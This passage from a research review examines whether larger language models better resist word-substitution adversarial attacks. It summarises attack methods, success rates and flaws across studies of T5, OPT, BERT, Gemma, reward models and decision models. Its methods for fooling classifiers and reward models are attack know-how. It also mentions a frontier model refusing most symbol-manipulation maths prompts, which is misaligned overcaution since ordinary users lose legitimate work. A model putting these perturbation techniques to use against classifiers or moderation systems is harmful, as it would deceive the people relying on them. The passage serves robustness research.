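The gradient shows which words influence the loss most and which changes would raise it. For an influential word, the program uses DeepFool, a method from image recognition, to find possible replacements. It discards any whose cosine similarity to the original word is below a threshold. It then puts each remaining candidate j into the text, which moves the text's vector from e to e_j, and chooses the candidate with the largest value of

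|(e_j − e)·v| / ‖v‖.

This is the distance the text moves along the gradient. The program makes that replacement and repeats the process for a set number of rounds.

TextFooler tries each candidate word on the model and measures the damage. This program instead predicts the damage from the gradient, which is accurate only for small changes to the input, and swapping a word can be a large change. The published formula also takes an absolute value, so a replacement that would lower the loss can score as high as one that would raise it. If the program follows the formula exactly, some of its substitutions may help the model. These weaknesses probably matter less when comparing sizes within a model family than when comparing families.

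### Size within T5, OPT and Llama

The table gives success rates in percent, as Yang and colleagues printed them.

| Model | IMDB | SST-2 | MRPC | AGNews | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-60M | 84.9 | 73.0 | 95.9 | 58.1 | 59.5 |
| T5-220M | 94.6 | 86.2 | 92.0 | 41.0 | 58.2 |
| T5-770M | 83.1 | 94.0 | 77.7 | 29.0 | 24.6 |
| T5-3B | 64.4 | 84.4 | 87.4 | 21.0 | 13.2 |
| T5-11B | 66.0 | 76.7 | 92.0 | 15.3 | 11.1 |
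| OPT-125M | 23.0 | 15.9 | 21.8 | 25.9 | 27.9 |
| OPT-350M | 19.2 | 14.4 | 24.7 | 27.5 | 29.4 |
| OPT-1.3B | 18.6 | 12.9 | 15.5 | 28.3 | 28.0 |
| OPT-2.7B | 16.8 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 23.4 | 23.5 |
| OPT-6.7B | 16.4 | 10.4 | 13.1 | 23.5 | 21.5 |
| OPT-13B | 15.0 | 18.5 | 11.6 | 18.1 | 20.2 |
| Llama-7B | 13.5 | 15.3 | 11.0 | 21.6 | 23.3 |
| Llama-13B | 13.0 | 15.7 | 11.9 | 17.7 | 26.6 |

Larger T5 models were much harder to attack on the two topic datasets. On DBpedia, the attack success rate fell from 59.5% for the smallest model to 11.1% for the largest. The rate did not fall steadily with size on the sentiment and paraphrase datasets. On SST-2, it rose across the three smallest models, which on their own would suggest that larger models are easier to attack. It reached 94.0% at 770 million parameters, then fell to 76.7% for the largest model, slightly above the rate for the smallest. On MRPC,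 the rate fell to its lowest value at 770 million parameters and then rose.

Two of the T5-11B figures are doubtful. On AGNews, the model's accuracy fell from 92.1% before the attack to 84.7% after it, so the attack overturned 8% of the model's correct answers. The printed success rate of 15.3% is the share of all items that the model got wrong after the attack. With the corrected figure, the success rate fell by 50 percentage points between the smallest and largest T5.

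The IMDB success rate of 66.0% for T5-11B conflicts with a second table, in which Yang and colleagues compare T5 with Flan-T5, a version trained further on more than a thousand tasks. That table lists 47.5% for T5-11B and 66.0% for Flan-T5-11B, so one of the two tables must contain the wrong row. The success rate on IMDB fell across the T5 series by 19 points if the first table is right, or by 37 points if the second is.

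OPT's rates are much lower and change more steadily. Between 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters, the success rate fell on all five datasets. At 13 billion, it fell again on four of them but jumped to 18.5% on SST-2, the highest of any OPT model on that dataset. On IMDB, the rate fell from 23.0% to 15.0% as model size increased about a hundredfold, or about four points for each tenfold increase.

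OPT's improvement looks bigger in accuracy under attack, which rose on IMDB from 66.4% for the smallest model to 80.2% for the largest. Some of that gain comes from higher clean accuracy, which rose from 86.2% to 94.3%. If the attack had been equally effective against both models, the largest would still have kept about 72.6% accuracy. So roughly six of the 14 points come from higher clean accuracy and the other eight from resistance to the attack.

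The larger of the two Llama models is less than twice the size of the smaller. It was harder to attack on two datasets and easier on three, and the gap never exceeded four points.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuning method produced some of these trends, using a few of the models on IMDB. Varying the precision of the stored parameters across three levels changed the attack success rate by about two points for T5-770M and half a point for OPT-1.3B. Switching between LoRA and full fine-tuning changed it by less than half a point in three models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. These shifts are too small to account for OPT's eight-point fall.

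Differences between individual training runs may matter more. T5-220M was less accurate than T5-60M on unaltered IMDB reviews (80.1% versus 84.8%), which suggests its fine-tuning went badly. Yang and colleagues give only one result for each model and dataset, so a poor run could distort any of their results.

They also don't report having human readers check that the altered texts kept their meaning. This is a particular problem on MRPC, where the task is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. In one example, the attack turned "install a new culvert" into "mount a nouvelle drains" in the first sentence and changed "culvert" to "septic" in the second. After these changes, a model may be correct to judge that the two sentences no longer match.

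### Miniature versions of BERT

The smallest OPT model is about the size of BERT-base. Two studies used smaller models, miniature versions of BERT. The smallest of these, BERT-tiny, has two layers and represents each word piece with 128 numbers, compared with BERT-base's 12 layers and 768 numbers.

Ni, Sun and Liu (2024) tested four of these models with their Reversible Jump Attack, a random search that needs only the classifier's scores. At each step, the program proposes to change one more word or to restore one it has already changed. It picks replacements at random from words that both a masked language model and a synonym dictionary suggest. It favours altered texts x′ with a high value of

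(1 − F(x′)) × Sem(x, x′),

where F is the classifier's confidence in the correct label and Sem measures the altered text's similarity to the original, x. The program sometimes accepts a step that lowers this value, which lets it back out of dead ends that would trap a greedy attack. A second routine then tries to undo changes that the attack can do without. The search runs for up to 1,000 rounds per text.

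The test used Emotion, a dataset of short texts that each express one of six emotions. The attack succeeded on 99.9% of texts against BERT-tiny, 98.4% against BERT-small and 97.5% against BERT-medium. The table lists 9.2% for BERT-mini, probably a misprint for 99.2%. It also lists the same dimensions for tiny and mini, and for small and medium. Ni and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust.

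If the misprint is what it seems, the trend is consistent but very small. The attack succeeded nearly every time, so the success rate could differ little between models. The share of words changed is more informative, rising from 5.7% for BERT-tiny to 7.0% for BERT-medium, or from about 1.1 words to 1.3 in texts averaging 19 words. In Ni and colleagues' main experiments, the attack succeeded on 97.3% of texts against DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT-base that is still larger than BERT-medium. It changed 7.1% of the words, so the gain from size had more or less levelled off by that point.

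Li, Ni and colleagues' *Deceiving Question-Answering Models* (2024) used a longer series of models, from BERT-tiny to BERT-large, and a different kind of task. In SQuAD 1.1, a model answers a question by picking out a stretch of text from a Wikipedia passage. Their attack, QA-Attack, scores every word of the passage by how far the model's confidence in its answer falls when the word is missing, and again by the attention weight a separate T5-based model gives the word. It adds the two scores and targets the five highest-ranked words, for which BERT suggests replacements.

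Li and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer, and with exact match, which credits only identical answers. On a scale of 0 to 100, F1 under attack was 5.7 for BERT-tiny and 7.2 for BERT-large, with BERT-mini and BERT-medium in between. The researchers take this as evidence that deeper models are better protected.

However, their table contains an error. It gives exact-match scores of 11.8 to 14.3, about twice the F1 scores. An answer identical to the reference gets full marks on both measures, so the average exact match cannot be higher than the average F1. The labels may be swapped, since another table in the study labels F1 scores as exact match. The figures for BERT-medium are also identical to those for BERT-base in a third table.

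Even with the right labels, these scores could not show that size helps, because Li and colleagues do not report the small models' scores before the attack. BERT-base's F1 fell from 88.5 to 6.4 under attack, so it kept about 7% of its score. BERT-tiny would have kept the same share if it had started at about 78. If it started lower, which is likely for a model with two layers, it lost a smaller share than BERT-base did.

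Some of QA-Attack's changes alter the facts in the passage. In a text about the Duchy of Normandy, the program replaced "Richard I of Normandy" with "William I of Normandy", and the model's answer to who ruled the duchy changed to "William I of Normandy". This counts as a successful attack, even though the new answer is a reasonable reading of the altered passage.

### Size and an extra stage of training

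Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, compared different sizes of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, an older decoder-only family from OpenAI. "Transfer learning" in the title refers to training a model on one dataset before fine-tuning it on another, not to transfer attacks. Every attack in the study searched directly against the model under test.

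Turbal and colleagues fine-tuned models to detect three kinds of biased text: hate speech, political bias and gender bias. They trained each model on 600 examples of the target task, either directly or after first training it on 12,000 examples of one of the other two. They then attacked it with TextFooler and with A2T, a white-box attack that ranks words by their gradients and looks for synonyms in the same kind of adjusted word vectors as TextFooler.

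The next table averages their success rates, in percent, over the two attacks and three datasets.

| Model | Parameters | Target task only | With the extra stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 46.5 | 53.0 |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 41.5 | 49.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 40.6 | 44.7 |
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 43.9 | 48.8 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 40.5 | 45.3 |
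| GPT-2 large | 762 million | 44.2 | 44.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 49.5 | 52.1 |

Turbal and colleagues write that, before the extra stage, attack success fell with size in BERT and RoBERTa and rose with size in GPT-2. In their own figures, however, attacks succeeded about three percentage points more often on the larger BERT model, and the fall in RoBERTa was less than one point. Each test set had 1,000 texts, so a success rate near 45% has a standard error of about two points on one dataset, or about one point when averaged over three. The RoBERTa difference could easily be chance, and the BERT difference is not far outside the range that chance could produce.

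The rise in GPT-2 depends almost entirely on the XL model. The three smaller versions show no trend overall, although on gender bias alone the success rate climbed with each increase in size, from 39.7% to 50.9%. XL was also the only GPT-2 model that Turbal and colleagues trained with LoRA. They also used LoRA for Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) and Gemma 2B, which had success rates of 50.0% and 55.9% before the extra stage, higher than any model in the table. LoRA made no difference in Yang and colleagues' tests, but those models had at least 25,000 training examples from IMDB. LoRA might well matter more with only 600 examples.

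Size had a clearer effect on how much the extra stage weakened the models. The extra stage raised the attack success rate by 6.5 points for BERT-base and 1.6 for BERT-large, and by 7.5 and 4.1 points for the two RoBERTa models. In GPT-2, the increase was about five points for the two smaller versions, less than one for the large version and 2.6 for XL. Turbal and colleagues conclude that larger models are more resilient to the harm that transfer learning can do. This seems right for the encoders, but it is a narrower claim than that larger models resist attacks better. After the extra stage, BERT-large was slightly easier to attack than BERT-base had been without it.

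### Comparing families of similar size

The difference in attack success between T5 and OPT is much larger than most of the effects of size. On IMDB, Yang and colleagues' attack succeeded on 64.4% of reviews against T5-3B and 16.8% against OPT-2.7B. This gap of almost 48 points is six times the effect of a hundredfold increase in size within OPT. Yang and colleagues conclude that decoder-only models are more robust to synonym attacks than encoder-decoder models.

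Their topic classification results do not support such a general rule. With the corrected AGNews figure, the attack succeeded on 8% of items against T5-11B and 18% against OPT-13B. On DBpedia, the rates were 11% and 20%. T5 was more vulnerable than OPT at small sizes but less vulnerable at large ones.

The attack also replaced many more words for T5 than for OPT. On IMDB, it replaced 9.3% of the words for T5-60M and 3.7% for OPT-125M, or about 26 and 10 words in a review of average length. On SST-2, it replaced 14.3% and 6.1%, or roughly three words and one. Yang and colleagues define this rate as how much of the text the attack must alter to change the model's answer. By that definition, OPT is the more fragile family, because its answers changed after fewer replacements. Yang and colleagues, however, count T5's higher rate as a further sign of weakness, which seems inconsistent with their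 definition.

Perhaps the program simply found fewer usable replacements for OPT. The paper does not give the number of rounds or the similarity threshold, so it is difficult to tell whether the attack put the same effort into both families. The comparison would be much easier to interpret if the program had kept searching until it had replaced the same share of words for every model, say 10%.

A comparison with GPT-2 also suggests that the attack was weak against OPT. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a good white-box attack should succeed at least as often. In Turbal and colleagues' tests, TextFooler succeeded on an average of 58% of texts against the smallest GPT-2, which has the same general design and about the same size as OPT-125M. A2T, which relies on gradients, succeeded on only 30%. The datasets are different, but OPT's rates of 16% to 28% at that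 size are probably low in large part because the search was guided by gradients, and TextFooler might have succeeded much more often.

Yang and colleagues also tested how the form of the output affects the result. On IMDB, they compared OPT models that had a classification head with OPT models that produced the label as a word, which they call prompt tuning.

| Model | Success rate, label as a word (%) | Success rate, classification head (%) |
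|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 23.0 | 31.5 |
| OPT-350M | 19.2 | 27.4 |
| OPT-1.3B | 18.6 | 18.2 |
| OPT-2.7B | 16.8 | 17.8 |
| OPT-6.7B | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| OPT-13B | 15.0 | 16.4 |

The head made the two smallest models about eight points easier to attack but made little difference to the rest. The largest model's advantage over the smallest therefore nearly doubled, from 8 points to 15. Most of that advantage came between 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and the next tenfold increase in size added less than two points.

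Yang and colleagues suspect that DeepFool finds the best attack direction more easily when the model ends in a simple classification layer. If so, the attack succeeds more often because it suits that layer, and the model may process the text just as well. It is not clear why this would affect only the smallest models. The size of the benefit in this series depends on the choice of classification layer, which is separate from the pretrained model.

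In Turbal and colleagues' tests of models with about 350 million parameters, the decoder-only design was no safer than the encoder RoBERTa-large. Before the extra training stage, the attacks succeeded on 40.5% of texts against GPT-2 medium, a decoder, and 40.6% against RoBERTa-large. They succeeded on 49.2% against BERT-large, which differs from RoBERTa-large mainly in pretraining. In this small comparison, pretraining appears to matter more than either design or size.

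### BERT and Gemma as misinformation detectors

Of the studies covered here, the results from BODEGA, Przybyła and colleagues' benchmark, conflict most often with the idea that newer and larger models are safer. BODEGA covers four tasks that a content-moderation system might perform: checking claims against evidence from Wikipedia and detecting articles from hyperpartisan news sources, propaganda techniques in single sentences, and rumours in Twitter threads. Each attack set contains about 400 texts.

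The classifiers were a BiLSTM with about a million parameters and no pretraining, BERT, and two versions of Gemma, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. Przybyła and colleagues list BERT at 340 million parameters, but they describe it as the base version and name the base model's files, so it actually has about 110 million. They fine-tuned all of BERT's parameters and used a compressed form of LoRA for Gemma.

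Before any attack, the 7-billion-parameter version of Gemma had a higher F-score (a measure that combines missed detections and false alarms) than BERT in fact-checking, at 0.97 compared with 0.94. In rumour detection its score was lower, at 0.72 compared with 0.75.

Eight attacks searched against each classifier, with no limit on queries. Five of them are BERT-Attack, TextFooler, PWWS, genetic search and SememePSO. BAE resembles BERT-Attack but can also insert words, DeepWordBug changes letters, and SCPN paraphrases the whole text. The benchmark gives each altered text a score of

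change × semantic similarity × character similarity.

The first factor is 1 if the classifier's label changed and 0 otherwise. A separate model rates semantic similarity from 0 to 1. Character similarity is 1 minus the ratio of single-character edits to the length of the longer text. The benchmark averages the scores over all texts, and a higher average means a more vulnerable classifier.

An attack that changes the label on 80% of texts, with a semantic similarity of 0.70 and a character similarity of 0.95, would score about 0.53. A different attack could get the same score with fewer successes and smaller changes. A difference in score between two classifiers may therefore mean that attacks succeeded more often against one of them, or that they needed smaller changes to the text.

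The attacks have two settings. A targeted attack starts with a text that the classifier has correctly flagged as non-credible and tries to make it pass as credible. An untargeted attack uses every text, and any change of label counts as a success, even one that corrects the classifier's mistake. The table shows the best score from the eight attacks.

| Task and setting | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
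|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news, targeted | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Hyperpartisan news, untargeted | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Propaganda, targeted | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Propaganda, untargeted | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Fact-checking, targeted | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Fact-checking, untargeted | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Rumours, targeted | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
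| Rumours, untargeted | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Mean, targeted | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Mean, untargeted | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

The BiLSTM was the most vulnerable classifier in every row of the results, but the results for the pretrained models are mixed. Przybyła and colleagues emphasise that attacks on Gemma were up to 27% more successful than those on BERT. This is the relative increase in targeted fact-checking, where Gemma 7B scored 0.52 and BERT 0.41, an absolute difference of 0.11.

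BERT also did best in targeted attacks on propaganda and rumours, by smaller margins. On hyperpartisan news, however, Gemma 7B was much safer (0.31 against BERT's 0.57), and that result alone makes it slightly safer than BERT on average. In untargeted attacks, Gemma 7B did better than BERT on two tasks, slightly worse on rumours and somewhat worse on fact-checking.

Several of the gaps are too small to support firm conclusions. Only about 30% of the sentences in the propaganda dataset contain propaganda, so the targeted test had at most about 120 texts per classifier, and a difference of 0.03 could easily be chance. The classifiers were also tested on different texts, because each targeted test included only texts its classifier had flagged correctly.

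Gemma 7B's good result on hyperpartisan news may partly reflect a bias towards one label. Its targeted score was much lower than its untargeted score, while BERT's two scores were almost the same. A classifier that tends to label articles hyperpartisan would be harder to push towards "credible" than the other way. Gemma 7B still took more queries to attack, with the best targeted attack using about 2,300 per article, compared with about 750 on BERT.

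Although these results take the best of eight attacks, most of them almost certainly come from word substitution. BERT-Attack had the highest average score over the four classifiers on three of the untargeted tasks, and genetic search had the highest on propaganda. The letter-changing and paraphrasing attacks scored much lower.

BERT and Gemma differ in design, pretraining and fine-tuning method as well as size, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one of these. The two Gemma models allow a better comparison of size. In targeted attacks, the larger one scored 0.26 lower on hyperpartisan news and within 0.03 of the smaller one on the other tasks. In untargeted attacks, it scored 0.06 to 0.10 lower on three tasks and 0.01 higher on fact-checking. Within this family, the larger model was safer or about as safe in every test. Przybyła and colleagues suggest that smaller models may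 be the better choice where people have a motive to deceive the system. That advice may suit a fact-checking service choosing between BERT and Gemma, but would be poor for someone choosing between Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B to screen for hyperpartisan news.

### Effects of size by study

The table compares the smallest and largest models in each series. The results for Turbal and colleagues are from before the extra training stage.

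| Study | Size range | Attack | Effect of greater size | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | T5, 60 million to 11 billion | Gradient-guided synonyms | Success down 19 or 37 points on IMDB and 50 on AGNews, up 4 on SST-2 | One training run per model; conflicting figures for T5-11B |
| Yang and colleagues | OPT, 125 million to 13 billion | Gradient-guided synonyms | Success down 8 to 10 points on four datasets, up 3 on SST-2 | The attack changed few words and may be weak against OPT |
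| Yang and colleagues | Llama, 7 to 13 billion | Gradient-guided synonyms | Between 4 points down and 3 up | Narrow size range |
| Ni and colleagues | BERT-tiny to BERT-medium | Reversible Jump Attack | Success down 2 points | Success close to 100% at every size |
| Li and colleagues | BERT-tiny to BERT-large | QA-Attack | Score under attack up about 2 points | No unattacked scores by size; unreliable labels |
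| Turbal and colleagues | BERT, 110 to 340 million | TextFooler and A2T | Success up 3 points | Only 600 training examples |
| Turbal and colleagues | RoBERTa, 125 to 355 million | TextFooler and A2T | Success down 1 point | Only 600 training examples |
| Turbal and colleagues | GPT-2, 117 million to 1.5 billion | TextFooler and A2T | Success up 6 points | LoRA for the largest model only |
| Przybyła and colleagues | Gemma, 2 to 7 billion | Best of eight, targeted | Score down 0.26 on hyperpartisan news, within 0.03 on the rest | Different texts for each model |
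| Przybyła and colleagues | BERT to Gemma 7B | Best of eight, targeted | Score down 0.26 on hyperpartisan news, up 0.03 to 0.11 on the rest | Design, pretraining and fine-tuning also differ |

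## Word changes against prompted models, reward models and decision models

In all the direct attacks described so far, researchers had fine-tuned the target model for its task. Many language models now work without that step. A chatbot labels a film review when a user asks, a reward model scores how good an answer is, and a decision model chooses among options that a developer writes for each request. An attacker can still swap words in all these cases, and in more places, but a successful attack means something different.

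### The instruction and the text

*From Insight to Exploit* (2025) explains that a prompted model replies in ordinary words, so a program has to map the reply to a label. Unlike a fine-tuned classifier, which always returns one of its labels, a prompted model may write something that matches none of them. Researchers usually count such a reply as an error.

Prompting can hide the confidence scores that guide most attacks, but an attacker can recover them from an open model. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) asked open models multiple-choice questions and read the raw scores for the letters A to D. They converted these scores to probabilities with softmax and used them to guide the search, as they would a classifier's scores.

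Changing the instruction affects every item the model judges under it, while changing the text of one item affects only that item. The developer normally writes the instruction, so an outsider who posts a review controls only the text. Tests that alter the instruction therefore mostly measure how sensitive a model is to its developer's wording.

### PromptRobust and the Llama 2 series

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, attacked the instruction. For an instruction P and a set of texts x with labels y, they looked for the change δ that does the most damage over the whole set:

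max over δ in C of Σ L(f([P + δ, x]), y),

where f is the model, L is its loss, C is the set of permitted changes, and the square brackets join the instruction to the text. The search has to try each candidate instruction on many texts, so finding one harmful instruction took about 100 passes through the data.

The word-change attacks were adapted versions of TextFooler and BERT-Attack. One instruction asked the model to act as a mathematics instructor and "calculate the answer" to a problem. TextFooler changed "instructor" to "prof" and "answer" to "address".

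The next table shows how much the word changes lowered each model's performance, as a percentage of its performance with the original instruction. The last column gives accuracy on SST-2, the sentiment dataset, before any attack.

| Model | Parameters | Drop, TextFooler | Drop, BERT-Attack | SST-2 accuracy before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 0.8 billion | 20 | 21 | 94.8 |
| Vicuna | 13 billion | 80 | 84 | 21.1 |
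| Llama 2 chat | 13 billion | 68 | 74 | 90.3 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 14 | 16 | 95.9 |
| ChatGPT | undisclosed | 32 | 34 | 92.9 |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 18 | 27 | 96.1 |

Word changes did more harm on average than typos or added sentences. Zhu and colleagues saw no clear correlation between size and robustness across these models, and the smallest did far better than both 13-billion-parameter models. But the models differ in much more than size. Flan-T5-large and UL2 were also trained on a large collection of labelled tasks, so they could probably guess what to do with a film review even when the instruction was garbled. Vicuna scored 21.1% on a two-label task, where guessing would get 50%, so it must often have failed to give a usable label even without an attack.

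GPT-4's figures are not comparable with the rest because it was tested on instructions altered to mislead ChatGPT. Searching for alterations that mislead GPT-4 itself would have cost too much. Such instructions transferred poorly from ChatGPT to other models, lowering Flan-T5-large's performance by about 5% and UL2's by 3% to 8%.

The chat versions of Llama 2 allow a fairer comparison of sizes because they share their fine-tuning data and methods. Zhu and colleagues tested the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions on SST-2 and on CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. The largest version usually did best with the original instructions, but a smaller version sometimes beat it under attack. The study describes larger models as "typically more robust" in one place and stresses the exceptions in another. It compares accuracy under attack, which depends partly on accuracy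 without an attack. Results from two datasets and one model series are weak evidence for or against an effect of size on robustness.

It is also unclear how much of the lost accuracy in these tests came from misjudging the text. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the public AdvGLUE items, whose texts are already altered. Its average accuracy was 66.9%, compared with 81.5% on ordinary texts. When TextFooler had changed the instruction as well, accuracy fell to 10.7%, and on film reviews it was 2.0%. Random guessing would get about half the reviews right, so GPT-4 had probably stopped giving answers in the required form. Across all the models, adding three worked examples to the instruction cut the average drop from about a third to about a fifth, which also suggests that many failures came from confusion about the task.

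In a newer test on MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, Dubrovsky and colleagues altered both the instruction and the question. They compared versions of Llama 3.2 with 1, 3 and 11 billion parameters and versions of Qwen2 with 1.5 and 7 billion. For word changes they used BAE, which takes its replacements from BERT. They tested whether an attack could make a larger model perform worse than a smaller one from the same family, so they targeted the largest model in each comparison. In some runs, they searched specifically for questions that the target got wrong and the smaller models got right.

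They found that an attack could lower the target's score without affecting other models of the same family, so larger models have weak points that smaller ones don't share. The result doesn't show that larger models have more weak points, because a search aimed at the smallest model might have produced the opposite ranking.

### Reward models of three sizes

A reward model reads a request and a response and rates the response's quality with a single number, which developers use to train chatbots. Because the model gives no label for an attack to flip, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, edited a response that people had rejected until it scored higher than the one people had chosen.

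The size comparison covers three Skywork reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. It uses 100 requests, each with one chosen response and three rejected ones, and keeps only requests that every model ranked correctly before the attack. The attack closest to word substitution takes its replacements from ModernBERT, a masked language model. Another attack picks replacements using gradients, and a third makes crude edits such as deleting letters or swapping words. In the table, the number in brackets is the average number of search steps, with failed attacks counted as 512 steps.

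| Reward model | ModernBERT swaps | Gradient-guided swaps | Crude edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 95.0% (111) | 86.3% (230) | 86.0% (198) |
| 3 billion | 89.7% (180) | 68.3% (308) | 57.3% (347) |
| 8 billion | 93.7% (118) | 88.0% (166) | 84.0% (215) |

The 3-billion-parameter model was the hardest to fool with all three attacks. The 8-billion-parameter model was about as easy to fool as the smallest, and gradient-guided swaps fooled it sooner. Tamber and colleagues conclude that robustness does not necessarily increase with size or ordinary performance.

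There is only one model of each size, and the largest starts from Llama 3.1 while the other two start from Llama 3.2, so the peak in the middle may not be due to size. Training seems to matter more. Tamber and colleagues also built a reward model from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama, using far less preference data than the 26 million pairs behind the Skywork models. ModernBERT swaps fooled it on 99.3% of responses, after an average of 49 steps, compared with 180 for the Skywork model of the same size. Among the Skywork models, the average rose only from 111 steps at 1 billion parameters to 118 at 8 billion.

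At each step, the search program kept up to 16 versions of the response and tried 16 variants of each, for up to 512 steps. It could therefore score about 131,000 candidates per response, whereas the 2021 benchmark of defences allowed about 10,400 queries for an average film review.

Tamber and colleagues tested how the search budget affects attacks on retrievers, models that score how well a passage matches a search query. They attacked an ordinary retriever and one trained to resist crude edits. A search with 8 versions, 8 variants and 128 steps succeeded on 72.2% of passages against the ordinary retriever and 9.3% against the trained one. The full search raised those figures to 99.7% and 78.0%, so the smaller search had made the trained retriever look much safer than it was. They did not repeat this test on the reward models, but in a comparison of model sizes, a short search could likewise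 overstate the security of a larger model that merely takes longer to fool.

These attacks are looser than ordinary word substitution because they don't limit how far the text can drift from the original. Tamber and colleagues also did not check whether the edited response was still worse than the chosen one. In one example, the rejected response explained how to build a program that generates racial slurs. After 195 swaps, its closing steps included an instruction to make the program "almost useless" and a warning that racist content was illegal. The earlier steps were still harmful, but a higher reward model score for the edited response was partly justified.

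### Decision models and JevAdvBench

A typed decision model answers a developer's question about a text by returning one of several options, a level on a scale, or the probability that a statement is true. It does not generate text. The best-known example is TypeSafe's Jev. In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked Jev using 862 questions on tasks such as sorting support requests and moderating posts.

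The word-level attack finds the words that matter most to Jev's answer and replaces them one by one with substitutes from another language model. The character-level attack edits letters inside words, and the sentence-level attack rephrases one part of the text. In each attack, the next change depends on Jev's earlier answers.

Hu and colleagues counted results more strictly than most earlier studies did. They attacked only questions that Jev had answered correctly, submitted each altered text three times, and counted an attack as successful only if at least two of the answers were wrong. Unaltered requests got wrong answers only 0.17% of the time. Other language models then reviewed the altered texts and removed those whose correct answer seemed to have changed.

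| Attack | Queries allowed | Success before review | Success after review | Median queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 1,024 | 41.2% | 24.1% | 578 |
| Words | 256 | 27.5% | 9.1% | 109 |
| Sentences | 64 | 10.4% | 8.0% | 18 |

The 95% interval for the word-level result after review is 6.3% to 12.1%. Inserting arguments or commands into the text worked far better than any of these rewordings.

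Hu and colleagues flipped 0.8% of the sampled decisions when they used only the first proposal from each of the three attacks. The full search flipped 13.4% across the three attacks. A user who happens to phrase a request unusually is therefore unlikely to change Jev's answer, but someone who can keep trying has a reasonable chance.

Hu and colleagues then tested eight open decision models on the texts altered to attack Jev. The table shows how many of each model's correct decisions the word changes flipped, its accuracy on the original questions, and its size if its name includes one.

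| Model | Parameters | Accuracy before attack | Decisions flipped by word changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Jev-9B | 9 billion | 79.6% | 8.9% |
| CLM v0.1 | 8 billion | 51.3% | 10.0% |
| Kev-4B | 4 billion | 83.5% | 8.0% |
| Decider-4B v2.1 | 4 billion | 86.1% | 3.2% |
| StartLux 4B-Instant | 4 billion | 90.4% | 3.3% |
| jevhome-ettin-1b | 1 billion | 64.7% | 8.4% |
| Von 1.3 | – | 55.3% | 3.3% |
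| jevhome-E | – | 48.5% | 10.4% |

The rates show no clear order by size. Those for the 1- and 9-billion models are almost the same, and those for the three 4-billion models range from 3.2% to 8.0%. The eight models also choose answers in different ways. For example, some use the probabilities of answer letters, while others measure how closely each option matches the text. These rates are lower bounds because nobody searched for word changes against the open models directly.

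The closest thing to a size comparison is between Decider-4B and two versions of Decider-2B. The 2B versions lost 6.2% and 6.1% of their correct decisions, and Decider-4B lost about half as many. But the models also differ in training, and all three were tested on transferred texts.

### Tests on frontier models

Recent tests of the strongest commercial models mostly use typos, changed formatting or paraphrases. No published study appears to run a synonym search against several sizes of a current frontier model, so the effect of size on such a model's resistance to word substitution is unknown.

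The label "word-level" can hide this gap. In *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the label covers typos and spacing changes. These changes lowered even the largest models' accuracy by several points, and the commercial models lost about as much as the open ones. Paraphrases written by a language model did comparatively little harm. They are closer to synonym changes than typos are, but they weren't selected by searching for the most damaging ones.

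Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, put typos in 10% of the words in questions from four reasoning tests. When they replaced letters with adjacent ones on the keyboard, GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy with its reasoning mode on (14.7 points) than with it off (9.3 points).

Their results also hint at a benefit from size. On school mathematics problems, swapping adjacent letters lowered the scores of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by 20 to 28 points each, compared with 13 points for a model with 70 billion. However, the researchers attribute these drops mainly to typos breaking words into unusual pieces. A common synonym is usually made of familiar pieces, so the result may not carry over to word substitution.

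The only evidence on whether reasoning helps against synonym changes comes from a small model. StartLux 4B-AutoThink, which adds reasoning to the StartLux model in the table above, lost 4.5% of its correct decisions to JevAdvBench's word changes, compared with 3.3% for the version without reasoning. The difference is only a few questions, but it gives no sign that reasoning helps.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) rearranged the text of competition mathematics problems in 13 ways. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while open models generally lost more. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, largely because it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. A refusal, like an unusable label in the PromptRobust tests, counts as an error but doesn't mean that the model misread the problem.

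*LANTERN* (2026) tested small open models, including Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, and found no clear correlation between size and robustness to noisy or altered test questions. It suggests that the quality of the pretraining data matters more, although its tests do not isolate that factor.

### Why synonym changes rarely flipped Jev

Jev lost 9.1% of its correct decisions to synonym changes. In the original TextFooler study, BERT lost about 85% of its correct answers on IMDB. Models have improved a great deal since BERT, but that may not explain the whole gap, because the two tests also differ in almost every other way.

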